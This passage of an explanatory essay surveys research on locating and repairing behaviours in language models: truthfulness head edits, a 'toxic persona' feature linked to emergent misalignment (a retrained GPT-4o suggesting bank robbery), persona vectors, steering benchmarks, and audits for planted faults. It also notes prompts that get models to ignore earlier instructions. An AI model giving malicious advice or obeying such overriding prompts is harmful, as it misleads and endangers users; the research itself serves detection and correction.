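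They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because each layer adds to a running total that it passes on to the next. Similarly, a smaller coil could make up for the mistuned radio's oversized capacitor. So the researchers may have correctly located a stored fact without learning much about where to change it.

### Changing whether a model tells the truth

Some researchers infer in the other direction, taking a successful edit as evidence that they found the right part. Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a well-known example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier researchers used probes to choose the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adjusting the activity of those heads made the model more truthful.

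Wang and Veitch first made the same kind of adjustment to 16 random heads, and it was much less effective than on the chosen heads. But the adjustment came from the probing data, so it might have suited the chosen heads better. They therefore used training to find the best possible adjustment for each set of heads. The chosen heads then did about as well as fine-tuning (training the model further) without restricting the changes to particular heads, but random sets often did just as well.

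They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. For five of these heads, the edit made the model as truthful as fine-tuning did, and the probes had not selected any of the five. The experiment covers only one behaviour in one fairly small model, but one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't establish where the model represents truth.

### Turning down a toxic persona

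Researchers at OpenAI had more success using a feature to correct a fault. They had trained GPT-4o on insecure code, or on bad advice about a single subject, and found that it then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. For example, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when someone asked for ways to make money quickly.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features before and after this training. They picked 1,000 that had become more active and tested each one by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity as it runs:

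new activity = old activity + α × direction.

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. One feature with an especially strong effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malicious answers in the retrained copies.

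This is much closer to what Lazebnik wanted from a repairman, since the researchers had found an adjustable part and knew which way to turn it. But strong steering also made the models incoherent. The researchers used the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%, a rate that would be far too high in a product.

Several parts of the model also seem to have shifted together, as in a mistuned radio, so the fault was less like a single burnt part than it first appeared. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it get more facts wrong, while a feature related to sarcasm did increase factual errors. The retrained copies misbehaved in different ways, and no copy's behavior matched the effect of any single feature.

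A simpler repair worked better. Wang and colleagues trained a malicious copy on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of malicious answers fell to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that copy still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, the rates of some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal.

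Lazebnik thought that no one could repair a radio with several mistuned parts without knowing the theory. But training adjusts a model's weights automatically, so developers can repair a mistuned model without knowing what any of its weights do. This makes repair a weaker test of understanding for neural networks than for radios. Developers still need to know that something is wrong and have examples of what the model should do instead.

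The toxic persona feature may be more useful for noticing that something is wrong. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model gave no malicious answers on the usual test. Such answers appeared when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The signal at 5% could be an early warning or a false alarm, depending on later training, since a model that received no more bad data might never become malicious.

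The researchers also concede that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training. When they looked only at the model's activity on its training data, which did not require knowing the misbehaviour, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features whose activity increased most. But they had not worked out how to tell which of the 100 caused harm without testing for that harm.

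### Steering by personality

Anthropic's *persona vectors* start from a description of a personality trait, such as flattery, instead of a dictionary of features. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* explains that the vector is the difference between two averages:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

A developer can measure how strongly the vector is present to monitor the model, or subtract it while the model is running to suppress a trait that training introduced by accident. Subtracting it requires no retraining and is meant for a mistuned model, because it changes the strength of something that every model has to some degree.

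Researchers usually calculate these vectors while the model is acting as an ordinary assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that the same trait has a different vector when the model plays another character, and that these differences are associated with differences in how well steering and probes work.

As an invented example, suppose the vector for assertiveness is (3, 0) in the ordinary assistant and (0, 3) when the model is playing a pirate. Subtracting (3, 0) from the model's activity while it plays the pirate would leave its assertiveness unchanged and alter something else. Real vectors probably differ less. But the ordinary assistant's vector may be least accurate when the model has departed from its usual character, which is when a developer would particularly want to correct it.

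### Is it easier to ask?

A developer who wants a model to behave differently can also just tell it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with fine-tuning and several kinds of steering. They tried to make two small models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated requests. Another AI gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score was

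3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency),

or zero if any of the three was zero. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points therefore scores 1.5, and one that talks about the bridge and ignores the request scores nothing.

| Method | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning (three versions) | 0.62–0.74 |
| Steering with a direction trained for the purpose | 0.54 |
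| Steering with a difference between averages | 0.24 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 |

The difference between averages is calculated the same way as a persona vector, but this test used topics instead of personality traits. Stronger steering of every kind made the models worse at following the request. Amodei describes the same problem in a demonstration where Anthropic strengthened a Golden Gate Bridge feature and the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

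Wu and colleagues acknowledged that sparse autoencoders did badly partly because many of their features had poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by comparing their activity with users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose the best steering strength for each feature separately. On several of the websites' topics, the features then scored about as well as one fine-tuning method had in the earlier study. The comparison is not quite fair, because the new topics seem to have been easier. Prompting also did better on them, and it still outperformed steering.

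Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products. If strengthening a feature labelled "baseball" makes a model talk about baseball, the label is probably right. This is better evidence than Wang and Veitch's edits provide, because Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted only the strength of an existing feature, not its direction. Wang and Veitch trained their edits to produce the desired result, and that freedom let the edits work almost anywhere. Even a correct label doesn't explain how the model uses the feature when nobody is steering it.

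Prompting has an advantage in this comparison because developers train models to follow instructions. The same training creates a weakness when prompting is used as a repair, because users can sometimes write prompts that get a model to ignore its earlier instructions.

### How much of a model does a repairer have to understand?

Smith and colleagues argue that a decent approximation of what a model is doing could let researchers debug strange failures or detect deception. The toxic persona feature supports their argument, because it was informative even though nobody had traced its circuit. The success of venetoclax supports it too.

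In the older online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant similarly said that explaining an important part of a behaviour may be enough. The other wanted a much more complete explanation. On a scale where a crude model that only counts words scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 100, this participant roughly estimated that the older, less capable GPT-3.5 would score about 98. An explanation that recovers 90 points of GPT-4's performance therefore leaves 10 points unexplained, five times the difference between the two models. It might cover grammar and common facts, which much weaker models also get right, and miss everything that makes GPT-4 dangerous.

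The first participant replied that GPT-4 is probably much better in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere. If so, an incomplete explanation could still cover those places, but researchers could not tell from a score of 90 whether it did.

Developers who know about a fault can try a repair and test whether the model still misbehaves, even if their explanation covers very little of the model. Showing that a model has no hidden faults is much harder, because a fault could be in any part the explanation leaves out. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, and wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most of them reliably by 2027. In *AuditBench*, a tool that collected the models' continuations of ordinary text found the planted faults more often than any tool that looked inside the models, but it still missed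 them in 42% of searches.
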